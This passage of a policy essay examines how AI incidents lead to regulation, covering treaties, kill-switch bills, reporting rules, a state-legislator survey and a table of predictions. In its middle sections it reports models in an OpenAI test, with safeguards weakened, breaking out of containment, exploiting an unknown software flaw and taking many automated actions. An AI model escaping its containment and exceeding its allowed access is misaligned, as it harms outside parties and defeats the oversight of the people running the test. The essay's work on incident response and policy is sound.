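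The security expert Schneier (2026) argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that AI regulation would have to be global, which "feels like an impossible prospect", and he wants policy to turn to defence. But a global rule can start with only some countries. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol at first, and its restrictions on trade with outsiders gave others a reason to join. A similar agreement on AI could begin with the few countries that make advanced chips or train frontier models, though it would achieve little if China or the United States stayed out.

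Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties before a crisis and giving government testing institutes a formal role in responding to one. They cite the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which governments relied on central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies. Poorer countries had little influence on the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too. The same could happen with AI if only a few governments have proposals ready.

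### Whether rules made after an incident fit the problem

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) argues that Congress responded quickly to the Hugging Face intrusion but didn't address its actual cause. In Klonick's account, some people admired the models for being so capable, others feared them for the same reason, and a third group blamed OpenAI for poor containment. The security specialist Dan Guido, one of the third group, called the intrusion "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

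Klonick mostly agrees with the third group. OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test, but its announcement emphasised how capable and persistent the models were. Klonick calls this an example of "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps advertise its products. A kill switch addresses the problem as OpenAI described it, a machine too powerful to control. Klonick would instead require incident reports, independent audits of containment, liability for harm to outsiders, and security standards for internal tests.

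The AI Kill Switch Act supports this criticism, since as introduced it would not have covered the intrusion. A switch would also have helped little until someone noticed the intrusion, and by then the models had taken tens of thousands of automated actions. Klonick adds that the government can already use export controls as a crude off switch, as it did against Anthropic's models in June.

Klonick's explanation may be too reassuring. The models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, so they did more than take advantage of an obvious gap in security. A guest in Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics* also rejected the charge of hype, arguing that no laboratory would want such an incident. In Fortune (2026), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that such an incident had long been expected and that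 the world's best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one. If Toner is right, an audit might find a badly built test environment but could not certify that a well-built one would contain a more capable model.

Even so, Klonick's proposals fit the incident better than a kill switch does, and they would be useful whether the main problem was the models or the company. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the intrusion showed a need for better requirements on sharing information. A reporting rule is the clearest example of a useful proposal, because it could be adopted before anyone knows how dangerous the models are, and the reports would help to establish that.

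Leicht and Klonick both worry that a poor first response will be hard to replace. Klonick's example is the cookie notices on websites, which survive although they are widely considered ineffective. Leicht compares a badly chosen AI rule to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built against Germany after the First World War, which the German army went around in 1940. The first incident to reach national politics might concern deepfakes or lost jobs. Legislators would then take positions and write laws on that subject, and they would already have made up their minds when a later incident involved more dangerous systems.

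The FRONTIER Act shows how a national law could make a mistake harder to correct. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If Congress set weak duties, states could not try better ones in those areas. Ted Lieu has said he would reject a bill that makes the federal standard a maximum, and he is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

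But governments sometimes revise their first response. California replaced a weak chatbot law with a stricter one in less than a year. The Montreal Protocol let its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covered without negotiating a new treaty, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely. A frontier AI law could require regulators to review its thresholds every year and let them add new types of incident. This would make it less risky to act on incomplete evidence, though opponents could also use the reviews to weaken the law.

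Leicht expected near misses to attract almost no political attention. The Hugging Face intrusion was more than a near miss because it did some damage, but it injured no one and still led to a Senate hearing. Leicht underestimated how much attention a fairly harmless event could draw. Leicht's warning that attention may go to a remedy that doesn't fit has proved more accurate.

### Which remedies both parties accept

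An incident also has to lead to a remedy that enough legislators will support. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied this in American states before ChatGPT was released, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They e-mailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received replies from 129 offices in 44 states. They also traced the debates behind AI laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

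Sixty-five percent of the legislators thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But the parties disagreed about methods. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight or self-regulation.

The laws followed the same pattern. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that bias was a problem, so the sponsor dropped the requirement and kept a rule letting the public inspect how the software worked. The weaker bill passed unanimously. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 requirement to tell job applicants about AI analysis of their video interviews, but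 some Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote.

A real harm in another field helped the Idaho bill. Some who had opposed the bill became interested after a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union told legislators about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The bill also had a well-organised sponsor in the bail insurance industry, which stood to lose business if courts released more defendants without bail. Neither the lawsuit nor the industry's interest depended on a viral incident.

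The survey's response rate was about 2 percent, and legislators who answer a questionnaire about AI may care more about the subject than their colleagues. The case studies covered only laws that passed, so they cannot show how often party conflict stopped a bill. Jacobson and colleagues also think cooperation has become harder since 2022.

For frontier AI, the study suggests that reports and published risk plans will attract wider support than audits or powers to stop a model. SB 53 fits that prediction, but events in Congress in 2026 fit it less well. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, a Republican co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, and the Republican senator John Kennedy planned his own kill switch bill. Republicans who dislike detailed regulation of business may accept an emergency power they hope the government will never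 use. However, sponsoring a bill is much easier than passing one, and Stanciuc reported that there was no timetable for a vote.

### Predictions for three kinds of event

The evidence supports predictions about what will follow future incidents, provided that people can identify AI as the cause fairly quickly and the political system stays much as it is. "Amusing" here excludes jokes that insult a government or another powerful group, because those can draw a fast response, as India's reaction to Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi shows.

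| Event | Likely outcome | Likely scope | Observation that would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusing failure that hurts nobody | The company fixes the fault, and no statute follows | At most, a rule for one court or agency | Of the ten most widely shared failures in a year, two or more lead to new statutes within two years |
| Alarming incident with little damage | Hearings or investigations within three months, and a statute only if a bill exists and political leaders support it | Mostly reports, risk plans and audits from earlier drafts | A legislature with no earlier draft imposes costly duties on frontier developers within a year |
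| Injury to identifiable victims | Lawsuits, then a binding rule within two years if the victims have organised advocates | One type of product or user, with little effect on how companies train frontier models | Three such cases in different places lead to no binding rule, or one leads to limits on training frontier models in general |

Researchers would also need evidence that the incident influenced the statutes and rules in the table, such as a provision that drafters added because of it. Otherwise they would count laws that would have passed anyway.

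The safest prediction is that amusing failures will not lead to rules by themselves. No rule can be traced to Tay, the Pope's jacket or glue on pizza, and a company can usually fix an embarrassing fault before a legislature can meet. Such a failure might still prepare the public to respond to a later injury.

Responses to alarming incidents are harder to predict because officials can create an institution or spend money instead of restricting anyone. In November 1988 a graduate student released a worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* says the worm was not meant to do harm and dates government concern about cybersecurity to the day after the incident. Within weeks the Defense Department funded a centre to coordinate responses to such incidents, and in 1989 prosecutors charged the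 student under an existing hacking law, passed in 1986.

Sputnik led to a statute within a year, but the statute funded American education rather than restricting technology. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. If the next alarming AI incident involves a Chinese model, Congress may well respond similarly by funding faster American development. That would be consistent with the prediction in the table, which concerns restrictions, but it would disappoint anyone who had hoped a warning shot would lead to restrictions.

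The prediction about injuries rests mainly on the laws that followed teenagers' suicides and fake nude pictures. Cases involving children probably make it look stronger than it is. The death of a Belgian man who had talked to a chatbot led to no comparable law in Belgium, so the prediction does not cover injured adults without organised advocates. Very large numbers of deaths might also change the scope of the laws that follow, as the deadliest mass shootings seem to have done for American gun laws.

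An injury is more likely than a harmless incident to lead to a law, but the law will usually concern the product that caused the injury. If an AI-assisted attack on a hospital kills patients, the first new rules will probably cover hospital security. Leicht recommends that people who work on frontier AI ally with unions, AI ethicists and others whom a sudden incident might make influential. They could also borrow from child safety campaigners. One modest example is independent audits, which California requires for chatbots' risks to children under Adam's Law but still does not require for catastrophic risks under SB 53.
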